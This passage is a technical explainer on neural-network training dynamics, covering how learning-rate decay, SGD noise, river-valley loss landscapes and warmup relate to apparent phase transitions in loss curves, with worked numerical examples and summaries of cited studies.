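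### What cooling does to a posterior

If one measures a posterior's temperature against the average loss per example, it is 1/(nβ). The free energy of a region, with nβ in place of n, is

F ≈ nβL + λ log(nβ)

where L is the loss at the minimum of the region. Because nβ multiplies the loss in the exponent of the posterior, differentiating F with respect to nβ gives the average loss. Inside one region, therefore,

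mean loss ≈ L + λ/(nβ)

Cooling lowers the second term smoothly. The slope of the mean loss against temperature is λ. A less degenerate solution has a larger λ, so the same amount of cooling lowers its mean loss more. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, λ is half the number of directions, so each direction contributes 1/(2nβ) to the mean loss whatever its curvature, which physicists call equipartition.

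The polygon autoencoder of Chen and colleagues shows what happens at a transition. As in the earlier calculation, take the full squared error as the loss and drop the constant terms, so that the 5-gon and the 6-gon have equal free energies at nβ ≈ 445. With 1,000 examples, that means β ≈ 0.445. The formulas then give these values:

| nβ | Mean loss, 5-gon | Mean loss, 6-gon | Posterior share of the 5-gon | Mean loss, whole posterior |
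|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1037 | 0.0907 | 98% | 0.1035 |
| 312 | 0.0912 | 0.0754 | 90% | 0.0896 |
| 445 | 0.0845 | 0.0673 | 50% | 0.0759 |
| 570 | 0.0810 | 0.0631 | 10% | 0.0649 |
| 890 | 0.0766 | 0.0577 | under 0.1% | 0.0577 |

At nβ = 445, switching from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the mean loss from 0.0845 to 0.0673. Doubling nβ from 445 within the 6-gon region lowers it smoothly by another 0.0096. The mean loss over the whole posterior falls continuously, because the probability is split between the two polygons over a range of nβ. Between nβ = 312 and 570 it falls by 0.025, about twice as much as it would within either polygon alone. The jump is in the individual samples, each of which is close to one polygon or the other.

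Since n and β enter the posterior as a product, cooling at a fixed sample size can cross a Bayesian phase transition. Suppose nβ rises from 200 to 2,000 in one step, as it might after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. If the posterior reaches its new equilibrium, it becomes a 6-gon and its mean loss falls from 0.103 to 0.052. If it stayed a 5-gon, its mean loss would still fall from 0.104 to 0.072, a drop about 60% as large. The final loss distinguishes the two cases here only because the losses of both polygons are already known. For a large network they aren't, so a drop in loss during learning-rate decay doesn't by itself show whether a phase transition occurred.

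### Where SGD behaves like a posterior

All of this carries over to training only if SGD's long-run distribution resembles a posterior. Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, analysed a case in which it does. They replaced the separate steps of SGD with a continuous random motion

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √η dZ

where Z is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time that is equally strong in every direction. After a long time, the probability density of w is proportional to exp(−2L(w)/η). If the noise has variance s² for a single example and the batch size is B, the exponent becomes −2B·L(w)/(ηs²). This is a posterior with a flat prior and

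nβ = 2B/(ηs²)

Halving the learning rate then has the same effect as doubling nβ. Each direction of a bowl contributes 1/(2nβ) = ηs²/(4B) to the mean loss, which is the previous section's noise floor for small steps. So in this idealised case the noise floor and the term λ/(nβ) are the same.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, looked for the corresponding relation in a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps with a WSD schedule and varied only the final learning rate. Except at the lowest rates, the final validation loss followed a straight line:

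loss = 3.145 + 110 · (final learning rate)

Ending at 0.0003 instead of 0.0006 thus lowers the loss by 0.033. This linear relation has the same form as L + λ/(nβ), with the learning rate as the temperature. A large transition within this range should have broken the line if the network had time to undergo it. But the decay lasted only 1,000 steps, so the straight line is weak evidence against transitions that take longer.

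The loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to lowering the learning rate too fast for the earlier noise to fade.

The slope of 110 depends partly on the size of the gradient noise, so it isn't a measurement of λ. They use an estimate of that noise and a simplified version of Adam to convert the slope into about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the parameters. In a posterior, that many quadratic directions would add 2.5 million to λ. The conversion assumes that every steep direction has the same amount of noise, which is unlikely.

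### Where the analogy fails

In real networks, gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. In the noisy quadratic of Zhang and colleagues, the noise variance in each direction equals the curvature h, so the excess loss in that direction is about ηh/4 instead of ηs²/4. Setting this equal to 1/(2nβ) gives the direction a temperature of ηh/2, so a direction with curvature 1 is 10,000 times as hot as one with curvature 1/10,000. The total noise floor depends on the sum of the curvatures, so two solutions with the same λ can have very different floors.

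Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise in small image classifiers and found it confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. In their analysis, SGD's long-run distribution follows the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise it follows a different function, with minima elsewhere. The parameters also tend to circulate in loops, which doesn't happen in thermal equilibrium. In a small network trained for 100,000 passes through its data, the weights did move slowly and periodically.

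The noise also depends on where the parameters are. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) exactly solved a very small network that predicts y by multiplying its input x by two weights, u and w. Doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged, so a posterior spreads along a curve of equivalent solutions. SGD noise instead pushes the weights to the points where u² = w², at any positive noise level. The two distributions therefore differ completely along this curve, even at low temperature.

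The same network has a transition that the learning rate controls. If η/B is greater than

T_c = mean of xy / variance of xy

both weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. Below T_c it can learn. For example, if y is x plus noise of variance 9, and x has mean 0 and variance 1 with a bell-shaped distribution, then T_c = 1/11. Lowering the learning rate past this point really does change the solution. But T_c depends on the noise in the data, and the Bayesian formula, which uses only differences in loss and λ, doesn't predict it. An SGD run can therefore have a genuine temperature transition at a different place from the posterior's.

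Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) use "phase" in another sense in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*. Their diagram uses η/B as its temperature axis, and its three phases are regimes in which a network learns well, gets stuck or fluctuates too much to learn. They also point out that a network in training is not in equilibrium.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested a weaker version of the analogy. They trained image classifiers at fixed learning rates and estimated the mean loss U and the entropy S, a measure of how widely the weights spread. For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature T that would make U − TS lower at that learning rate than at any other. In a network too small to fit all its training data, such temperatures existed and rose steadily with the learning rate. A larger network behaved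 similarly at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature fell towards zero during training, because gradient noise disappears when a network fits every example.

This is good evidence that the learning rate acts somewhat like a temperature, but it doesn't establish that the weights follow a posterior, because the test compares only distributions that SGD produced. Researchers also define the temperature in other ways, such as the average kinetic energy of a parameter (*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, 2025), and these definitions may not agree.

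### Cooling makes solutions harder to leave

Even if SGD had the right long-run distribution, it might not reach it in time. Suppose a ridge separates two solutions and rises b above the run's current minimum. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the time to cross it grows roughly as exp(2b/η), where η is the learning rate. For b = 0.05, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the crossing about 10⁴³ times slower. In a bowl with a single minimum, by contrast, the speed of convergence per unit of summed learning rate does not depend on the learning rate.

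Cooling can therefore make a new solution more probable in equilibrium but practically impossible to reach. After a sharp decay, we should expect a run to stay near its current solution unless the ridge is very low or there is a way around it. This favours the noise-floor explanation for most sudden drops at decay, though it doesn't settle any particular case. The exponential law is only a rough guide for neural networks because it requires every minimum and saddle to have a full-rank Hessian. Degenerate solutions don't meet that condition, and neither do the polygons, which can rotate freely.

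### Signs of a real temperature transition

One sign is hysteresis, in which the result depends on whether the temperature is falling or rising. If a ridge separates two solutions, a cooling run keeps the old one even after the new one has become more probable. When the run warms up again, it keeps the new one past the point where the old one becomes more probable. The loss therefore drops at a lower learning rate than the one at which it later rises. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) shows hysteresis loops in models that learn a probability distribution, using an added force instead of temperature to favour one of two clusters.

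Ordinary noise can also produce a loop, because the loss lags behind the learning rate, as it did in the runs of Tissue and colleagues. That loop should close when the learning rate changes more slowly, but one caused by a high ridge stays open even at the slowest practical speed. Tissue and colleagues also observed that the loss goes back up when the learning rate does. This doesn't rule out a temperature transition, since a posterior that changed from a 5-gon to a 6-gon on cooling would also return to the 5-gon on warming.

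Near the critical temperature, runs that differ only in their random seed should also fall into two groups. In the polygon example at nβ = 445, the two mean losses are 0.017 apart, and the standard deviation of the loss within each polygon, √λ/(nβ), is about 0.006. The groups would overlap a little but still be recognisable.

*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a case in two-layer networks, although the experiments varied a penalty on large weights, not temperature. Near the critical penalty, some networks collapsed to a trivial solution while others stayed accurate. The transition point also shifted when each network started from random weights instead of the previous network's weights, which is a form of hysteresis. Two groups alone are not sufficient evidence of a transition, because runs can get stuck in different solutions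 at any temperature. At a real transition, the proportions of the two groups should change quickly as the temperature passes the critical value.

Varying the speed of cooling provides another test. If decay only removes noise, spreading it over ten times as many steps should spread the drop in loss over the whole period. If there is a transition, each run should still jump within a narrow range of learning rates. Slower cooling gives a run more time to cross the ridge, so more of the runs should jump, and at a somewhat higher learning rate. The runs need to be examined separately because they won't all jump at the same moment, and their average can be smooth, like the last column of the table.

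For plain SGD with small batches, repeating the experiment with a growing batch size instead of a falling learning rate also helps. A temperature transition should occur at the same η/B either way. If the drop appears only when η falls, step size is a more likely cause than noise.

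## Moving along a valley compared with switching between solutions

In the simplest noise-floor model, the parameters stay around one minimum and only their random spread changes. Real networks usually keep learning as well, but they can do so without switching to another solution. If the loss has the shape of a long valley, the parameters can move steadily along its floor while noise moves them back and forth between its walls. Moving along the floor can take a network far from where it started, to a region with different curvature, so it is easy to mistake for a phase transition.

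### The river and the hillsides

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed this picture to explain the loss curve of WSD schedules. While the learning rate is constant, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a comparable cosine run. It then drops sharply during the final decay, often ending below the cosine run's.

The river in their theory is a curve in parameter space. At every point on it, the gradient lies along the direction in which the loss curves least, which is the eigenvector of the Hessian with the smallest eigenvalue. The directions at right angles to this one are the mountain directions. Wen and colleagues assume that these have clearly larger curvatures than the river and that the river turns slowly. The simplest example has two parameters:

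L(x, y) = ½hx² − gy

The river is the line x = 0. It descends with slope g as y grows, and the valley walls have curvature h. The loss splits into a river part, which is the loss at the corresponding point on the valley floor (here −gy), and a hill part, which is the extra loss from being up on a wall (here ½hx²).

Their first theorem is about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters approach the river and then follow it at nearly the speed of a point that can move only along the river. Gradient descent with small enough steps also tracks the river, and k steps with learning rate η take it about as far as gradient flow goes in time ηk. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the progress per step. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), momentum helps on a very flat, slowly turning river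 mainly because it permits a larger learning rate.

For SGD, Wen and colleagues assume a straight river and noise of variance s² in each of the d − 1 mountain directions, with no noise along the river. After k steps at a constant learning rate, the expected loss is approximately

(river loss after time ηk) + ½(d − 1)ηs²

For a quadratic valley, the earlier noise-floor formula gives a hill part half as large, so the printed factor of ½ looks too big here. The factor does fit the decay schedule in the paper's next theorem, because the spread of the parameters lags behind the learning rate, which halves at once and then falls roughly as one over time. The explanation of WSD requires only that the hill part be proportional to η, which holds in both phases. During decay, the hill part shrinks while the parameters keep moving down the river by an amount that depends on the sum of the learning rates.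 The annealing law of Tissue and colleagues includes the same two effects.

In the two-parameter example, take h = 1, g = 0.01 and noise of variance 1 in x. After 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, the river part has fallen by 0.01 and the hill part is 0.0263, so the loss is 0.0163. A run at η = 0.01 has a lower loss after the same number of steps, 0.0015, although it has travelled a tenth as far along the river. If the faster run's learning rate is then reduced to 0.01, its loss falls to −0.0076 after another 250 steps, well below the slower run's. Movement along the river accounts for about 1% of this drop.

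The theorems assume that the parameters stay near a single river, so they can't tell us whether real networks do.

### Evidence from language models

Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and saved its weights after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss along the straight line between these two checkpoints was lower in the middle than at either end, as if the checkpoints lay on opposite walls of a valley. In a second run, they lowered the learning rate over the last 5 billion tokens. The loss fell steadily along the line from the weights at the start of this decay to those at its end.

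An ordinary bowl-shaped loss would produce the same two interpolation curves. At the noise floor of a bowl, two widely separated checkpoints are independent random displacements from the same minimum, so their midpoint has on average half their excess loss. On a line from a displaced point to the minimum, the loss falls all the way. The interpolations therefore support the noise explanation and show no ridge on these two lines, but they don't show that the network moved along a river.

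Runs that continued after a decay are more informative. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate shortly before 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and returned straight to the full rate after each of the first two decays. At all three points, the loss was within 0.006 of that of a cosine run planned for that length. So the early decays did little or no harm to later progress, as one would expect if they only brought the parameters down from the valley walls.

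Another of their results fits the simple picture less well. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 50 billion tokens, some with a cosine schedule and some with a WSD-like one, then continued for another 50 billion. The models that started with the WSD-like schedule ended with a lower loss, whichever schedule came second, even though the two schedules can give similar losses after the first half. In the simple picture, networks with the same loss and learning rate are equally far down the river, so their histories shouldn't matter. Wen and colleagues suspect that a long period at a low learning rate does damage that the loss doesn't immediately show.

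### Uncertain tokens as steep directions

To explain why language models might have such a valley, Wen and colleagues used a toy language of cities and their residents' names. The model has separate parameters for each city and learns how common each name is there. At the optimum, the curvatures of one city's loss add up to

U = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. If 99% of a city's residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name, U is 0.02. With ten equally common names, U is 0.9. Predictable cities therefore give flat directions and unpredictable ones give steep directions.

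Unpredictable names also make the gradient noisier. In this model, the noise covariance equals the Hessian at the optimum, so for small steps and a batch size of one, the noise floor of a city's loss is about ηU/4. Lowering the learning rate should therefore reduce the loss most for cities with unpredictable names.

The toy model reproduced the WSD loss curve. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that named residents of these cities, using a constant learning rate in one run and a decaying one in another. Decay lowered the loss more for cities with more varied names, although the rank correlation was only 0.388. For cities with predictable names, the average loss was slightly higher after decay than after the constant run. Improvement on only some kinds of token during a decay is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something new, because the noise floor differs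 between tokens.

### The 2025 study of the cooldown

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the final decay, or cooldown. They trained a language model with 210 million parameters for 26,400 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 6,600. They repeated the cooldown from the same checkpoint with different decay shapes and nine orderings of the data.

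For each shape, they averaged the weights of the nine resulting models. They defined variance as the mean loss of the nine models minus the loss of the averaged model, and bias as the loss of the averaged model minus that of a reference model with a much longer cooldown. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had more variance and less bias. This fits the river picture, in which a high learning rate moves the parameters farther downstream but scatters them more widely over the valley walls. The best shapes were in between, such as a linear decline that starts at 70% of the constant rate.

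In another experiment, they ran four cooldowns on separate portions of the data and averaged the final weights. The averaged models did better than the individual ones, but not as well as a single longer run. If the four models had ended in solutions separated by high ridges, the average would probably have had a high loss. The sharp drop in loss therefore didn't require the runs to scatter into separate solutions, but all four could still have switched to the same new solution.

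Dremov and colleagues consider their plots of the loss landscape strong evidence for a river valley. The plots show a valley at the start of the cooldown that gradually gives way to a basin. However, one axis of these plots is the line from the first checkpoint to the final model, so the loss is almost guaranteed to fall along it.

They also compared each gradient with Adam's running average of earlier gradients. On average, the two pointed in slightly opposing directions at the start of the cooldown and slightly similar directions at the end. We would expect opposing gradients if the parameters bounce between walls, but they also occur in a plain bowl. For one parameter at its noise floor, successive gradients have a covariance of −ηhs²/(2 − ηh). After a cut in the learning rate, the covariance is positive as long as the parameter's variance is more than about twice its new equilibrium value.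 So this measurement is evidence that the cooldown removes noise, but it doesn't show that there is a river.

Dremov and colleagues also tried to predict the next token from each layer of the network. Predictions from the last layers improved most during the cooldown, but the researchers drew no firm conclusions from this about what changes inside the network. Their study therefore explains much of the loss curve but does not show whether the solution changes.

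### Simpler and rival explanations

Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the interpolations on a language model with 160 million parameters and an image classifier with 334,000. Both showed the same valley and the same steady descent, so uncertainty about the next word can't be the only cause. Sharpness also rose during the decay in both networks, so a change in curvature at that point is normal and doesn't indicate a phase transition.

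Belloni and colleagues also examined an explanation by Schaipp and colleagues (2025), who had noticed that a bound from convex optimization closely matches the loss curves of language models. A convex function has no separate basins to switch between. Belloni and colleagues tested a condition weaker than convexity, which requires the downhill direction at each checkpoint to point broadly towards the final weights. It held almost everywhere they checked. This makes the convex explanation more plausible, though the test covers only points on the training path.

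*ScheduleFree+* (2026) also questions the need for a winding river, since convex bounds can predict the loss curve. In its experiments, a linear decay consistently did better than WSD for the same planned training length. The kernel regression model of Li, Chen and colleagues produces a WSD-like curve from a single bowl. Since neither the convex bounds nor this model involves a river, the curve's shape is poor evidence for one. Experiments on where progress happens give better evidence. *AMUSE* (2026) recounts that the training loss fell when updates excluded the few steepest directions, but not when they were restricted to those directions.

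Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, describe late training as a choice between basins. In their theory, noise with temperature τ, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, gives each basin the free energy

F = L + (τ/2) log det H

where det H is the product of the curvatures. Strong noise favours wide basins and weak noise favours deep ones. Because they assume that every curvature is positive, λ is the same in every basin, and the basins differ only in their loss and in a term that the Bayesian formula treats as a constant.

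In their experiments with a 170-million-parameter model, small batches led to wider regions of the loss landscape and large batches led to a lower loss. Dividing the learning rate by 16 had almost the same effect on the loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16. But a single valley whose width varies along its length could also explain these results. When Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size at different times, the loss curves later merged, which they say their theory can't fully explain. Merging is easier to understand if the runs share one valley than if each must cross a ridge to reach a new basin.

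### Why a one-dimensional river is an idealisation

Real valley floors have many dimensions. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that GPT-2 small has 5 million steep directions, which leaves well over 100 million flat ones. Wen and colleagues define a generalised river with any number of dimensions, on which the gradient lies among the flattest directions, but they leave most of its theory to future work.

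There may also be no clear gap between steep and flat directions. In the noisy quadratic of Zhang and colleagues, the curvatures run from 1 down to 1/10,000 with no natural dividing line. At η = 0.1, the excess loss settles over about 500 steps in a direction with curvature 0.01, and over about 50,000 steps in one with curvature 0.0001. In a run of 10,000 steps, the first direction belongs to the hillside and the second behaves like part of the river. In a run of a million steps, both belong to the hillside. The division between river and hill therefore depends on the schedule as well as the loss.

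A floor with many dimensions can also branch or meet another floor, and λ can change at such a meeting point.

### A valley floor where λ changes at one point

Consider a loss with three parameters:

L = a²(b₁² + b₂²)

The loss is zero on the line b₁ = b₂ = 0 and on the plane a = 0, which meet at the origin. At a point on the line with a ≠ 0, the loss rises in both b directions with curvature 2a² and stays at zero along a. At that value of a, the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε/|a|. The disc's area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.

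Among points where |a| and the distance from the line are at most 1, the volume with loss below ε is about 4π√ε, so λ = ½ at the origin. The rest of the plane also has λ = ½, because only a change in a raises the loss there.

| Position on the line | Curvature of the walls | Radius of the disc with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
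| a = 0 | 0 | unlimited | ½ |

Moving from a = 1 to a = 0.1 reduces the curvature a hundredfold without changing λ. Lau and colleagues note that λ is always a rational number, so along a path it must either stay constant or jump. An estimate of λ can still change gradually, because it depends on a region of finite size. At a = 0.1, for example, a ball of radius 0.2 includes part of the plane.

Moving from the line to the plane does change the singularity, but it differs from the Bayesian phase transitions described earlier, where a higher λ comes with a lower loss. Here both solutions have zero loss, so the plane has the lower free energy at large n. A transition could occur only if the prior favoured the line strongly enough to outweigh the plane's advantage at small n.

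Adding a slight slope along the line turns it into a river. Strictly speaking, λ is then undefined there, because points on a slope aren't minima. The river theorems also need steep walls, and these walls flatten as a approaches zero. The theorems therefore describe travel along the line but not what happens where λ changes.

### How noise causes drift along a level floor

On a level valley floor the gradient is zero, but noise can still push the parameters steadily in one direction. In the example, the gradient along a is 2a(b₁² + b₂²). When a is positive, this gradient is positive whenever noise moves b₁ or b₂ away from zero, in either direction. SGD therefore lowers a on average, moving towards the part of the valley where the walls are flatter.

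If the noise variance in each b direction is s² times the curvature, the average of b₁² + b₂² is about ηs², so each step reduces a by about 2η²s²a. One factor of η comes from the spread of the b parameters and the other from the step size.

With η = 0.01 and s² = 1, a halves in about 3,500 steps. Over those steps, the curvature falls to a quarter of its value and the noise floor falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. The loss drops substantially, but λ is still 1. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the start instead lowers the loss quickly, as the noise floor drops to 0.001 within several hundred steps, but it almost halts the drift, because a then needs about 350,000 steps to halve.

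Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analysed this effect for networks trained with squared error and fresh random noise on the labels at every step. Such a network first fits the training data. It then moves slowly through the set of parameters with zero training error, towards a lower value of

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ, w)‖²

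where f is the network's output and the gradient is with respect to w. At zero training error, this quantity is half the sum of the curvatures.

In one experiment, Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly went to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise but also fell to zero with it, over a much longer period that grew as 1/η². Slow drift is enough to produce this later fall, even though it looks like a new training stage on a graph. The drift may still have ended at a different λ, because a low-rank matrix usually corresponds to a more degenerate parameter setting.

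Their analysis covers about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the parameters move a distance of only about η^0.4. Damian and colleagues (2021) joined many such stretches and proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, followed the motion for about η^(−2) steps, long enough for the parameters to move a distance that does not shrink with η, and allowed other kinds of noise. They assume that the Hessian has the same rank everywhere along the floor. In the example, its rank is 2 on the line but 0 at the origin, so their theorem covers the drift towards a = 0 but not the arrival there.

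The effect may be small early in language-model training. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, then brought them all to 0.0006 over 3,000 steps so that the hill part would be the same. The final loss depended almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates. At equal sums, the lower rates did slightly better, which suggests that the valley narrows downstream and that noise slightly slows the descent. The runs were short, and Liu and colleagues point out that the effect could grow later if the valley becomes steeper.

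### Observations that separate drift from a switch

The learning rate affects the speed of each process differently. When travelling down a sloping river, runs with different learning rates should reach the same place once their learning rates, summed over steps, are equal, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps. For noise-driven drift, the sum of squared learning rates matters, so halving the rate quadruples the number of steps. Lowering the rate slows the crossing of a high ridge much more sharply, and the crossing time should vary widely between random seeds. But timing can't rule out a switch that crosses no ridge. In the example, a run can drift along the line to the origin and move onto the plane without climbing.

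For the same reason, a ridge between two checkpoints doesn't prove that they lie in separate basins. The loss rises to 1/16 on the straight line from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), but it stays at zero along the path through the origin.

Measuring the geometry is a more direct test. Drift changes how steep the valley's walls are, while a switch can change how many directions have walls. In the example, two directions raise the loss from the line, but only one does from most of the plane. In a real network, very small curvature is hard to tell from zero, so it helps to measure how fast the low-loss volume shrinks over a range of tolerances. At small tolerances, a change in λ alters that rate, but a change in curvature alone does not.

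A network's behaviour can reveal a switch between solutions only when the solutions compute different functions. In Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, switching from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lets the network reconstruct a sixth input. But if ab₁ and ab₂ are a network's outputs and the correct outputs are zero, the network behaves identically on the line and the plane, so no test of its outputs there can detect the change in λ.

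## Warmup and the apparent timing of early stages

A run with warmup takes smaller steps at first, so it reaches its early training stages later than a run that starts at the full learning rate. In simple cases one can calculate this delay exactly, and the network still passes through the same solutions. Warmup also makes higher learning rates usable, and in one experiment it determined whether a model gained a particular ability.

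### Reaching flatter regions before taking large steps

Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable where the sharpness exceeds about 2/η, and many networks start sharper than their planned peak rate allows. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation layers, which usually stabilise such networks. At a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier diverged within three steps. With a linear warmup to the same rate over 1,000 steps, its sharpness gradually fell and it reached 97.2% accuracy. The published accuracy for MetaInit, which instead starts the network in a flatter region, was 97.1%.

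During much of the warmup, the sharpness stayed close to the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, whatever the warmup's length. If the learning rate rises linearly to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, this limit falls from 200 at step 100 to 20 at step 1,000. A steady fall in sharpness during warmup may therefore just result from the schedule. Warmup did not help two popular image classifiers whose sharpness was already low at the start.

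Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, varied the peak learning rate and warmup length separately in image classifiers and small transformers. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps. For SGD, as long as the peak rate was a little below the point of divergence, test accuracy depended mainly on that rate and very little on warmup length. A longer warmup helped mostly by making higher peak rates usable, partly because it delayed and reduced catapults (brief rises in loss after too large a step).

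In a newer account, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, relate sharpness to the loss itself. They assume that

sharpness ≤ H₀ + H₁(L − L_min)

where L_min is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. The largest safe step then grows as the loss falls, which gives a reason to raise the learning rate early in training. In language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, an estimate of curvature did fall roughly in a straight line with the loss at first. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, also use a generalised smoothness assumption, and prove that warmup speeds up gradient descent.

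Alimisis and colleagues also trained the 70-million-parameter model at several constant learning rates and from two kinds of initialisation. Sharpness first fell, then began rising at the same loss in every run, after about a fifth of the total loss reduction. So the learning rate affects the step at which a run reaches this stage boundary, but not the loss at which the boundary occurs.

They then tested a schedule that multiplies the planned learning rate by C/loss whenever the current loss is above a constant C. It did about as well as a tuned linear warmup. But it makes stages harder to interpret, because a sudden drop in loss raises the learning rate. If the two change together, we can't conclude that the schedule caused the drop.

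### Protecting Adam in its first steps

There is an additional reason to start slowly with Adam. At the first step, its bias-corrected averages are the first gradient and its square. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives about +1 or −1 for every parameter whose gradient is well above δ in magnitude. Each of these parameters moves by about the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny or mostly noise. A common explanation of warmup is that it keeps the steps small until the averages include more gradients.

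Kalra and Barkeshli dispute part of this explanation. They measured preconditioned sharpness, the sharpness after rescaling the Hessian by Adam's per-parameter step sizes. It started at about 100,000 in one network and 1,000,000 in another, even though they computed each gradient from the whole dataset, which eliminates sampling noise. The stability limit they plot for a learning rate of 0.001 is about 38,000. The initial values are so high because some components of the first gradient are near zero, and Adam divides by their size.

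Starting the average of squared gradients from the first squared gradient instead of zero had benefits similar to warmup. Random starting values with the same overall size also helped. This favours the view that the problem is very small divisors, since random values contain no information about individual gradients. The two explanations still overlap, because averaging over more steps would also make near-zero divisors rarer.

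### Accumulated learning rate as a time axis

When the steps are small enough for gradient descent to follow gradient flow, progress depends on the accumulated learning rate

τ = Σηᵢ

which is the quantity S₁ in the annealing law of Tissue and colleagues. For a linear warmup to η over T_w steps,

τ ≈ ηt²/(2T_w) during warmup

τ ≈ η(t − T_w/2) afterwards

A warmup of 1,000 steps puts a run 500 steps behind one at a constant rate, and the gap remains while the rate stays at its peak.

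A network with two weights, u and v, shows how this shifts a stage. Its loss is (1 − uv)². The point u = v = 0 is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If both weights start at the same small value u₀, they grow as u₀·exp(2τ) near the saddle. The loss stays close to 1 for a while, then drops towards zero. Writing p for the product uv, the whole curve under gradient flow is

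p = 1/(1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀)·exp(−4τ))

With u₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, p reaches ½ after about 2,300 steps at a constant learning rate, and after about 2,800 with a 1,000-step warmup. The sharpness falls from 2 to 1 as p grows to ½, then rises to 4, although the network moves toward the same solution throughout. Sharpness also falls and then rises in the language-model runs of Alimisis and colleagues, who analyse the same kind of network.

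If the escape comes during warmup, the delay is shorter in steps but larger in proportion:

| Escape at constant rate (steps) | Escape with 1,000-step warmup | Delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 316 | 266 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 632 | 432 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.25 |
| 20,000 | 20,500 | 500 | 1.03 |

People often plot training on a logarithmic time axis, where distance corresponds to the ratio between step numbers. A delay of 500 steps is barely visible at step 20,000 but obvious at step 500. Warmup also moves early events closer together on this axis. Two escapes that occur at steps 50 and 200 with a constant learning rate are a factor of four apart, but with warmup they are only a factor of two apart.

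Warmup also changes the shape of each drop. At η = 0.01, the loss of the two-weight network falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between steps 157 and 250 with a constant learning rate, and between steps 561 and 706 with warmup. The drop takes more steps with warmup, but it looks twice as steep when the step axis is logarithmic. So a change can look more like a sudden transition just because it happened during warmup.

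### Replotting runs against accumulated learning rate

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this time axis in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, using a one-layer network trained to copy another network's output probabilities. A peaked distribution puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. They trained the network using SGD at twelve constant learning rates between 0.01 and 10, with batches large enough to keep noise low. The loss curves for each target distribution fell onto a single curve when plotted against τ.

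For peaked targets, their theory predicts that the loss along this curve falls linearly with τ while the network's predictions are still nearly uniform, and later falls as τ^(−1/3). This change comes from the mathematics of the output layer and does not require a switch between solutions, though on a graph it could look like two training stages.

They also replotted the losses of four Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. The models' learning rate rises over the first 1,430 of 143,000 steps. Plotted against step count, the losses from step 2,000 onwards appeared to lie on one curve and the earlier ones on another, with the break between steps 1,000 and 2,000, close to the end of warmup. Plotted against τ, the later curve began at step 512, which moved the apparent break to between steps 256 and 512.

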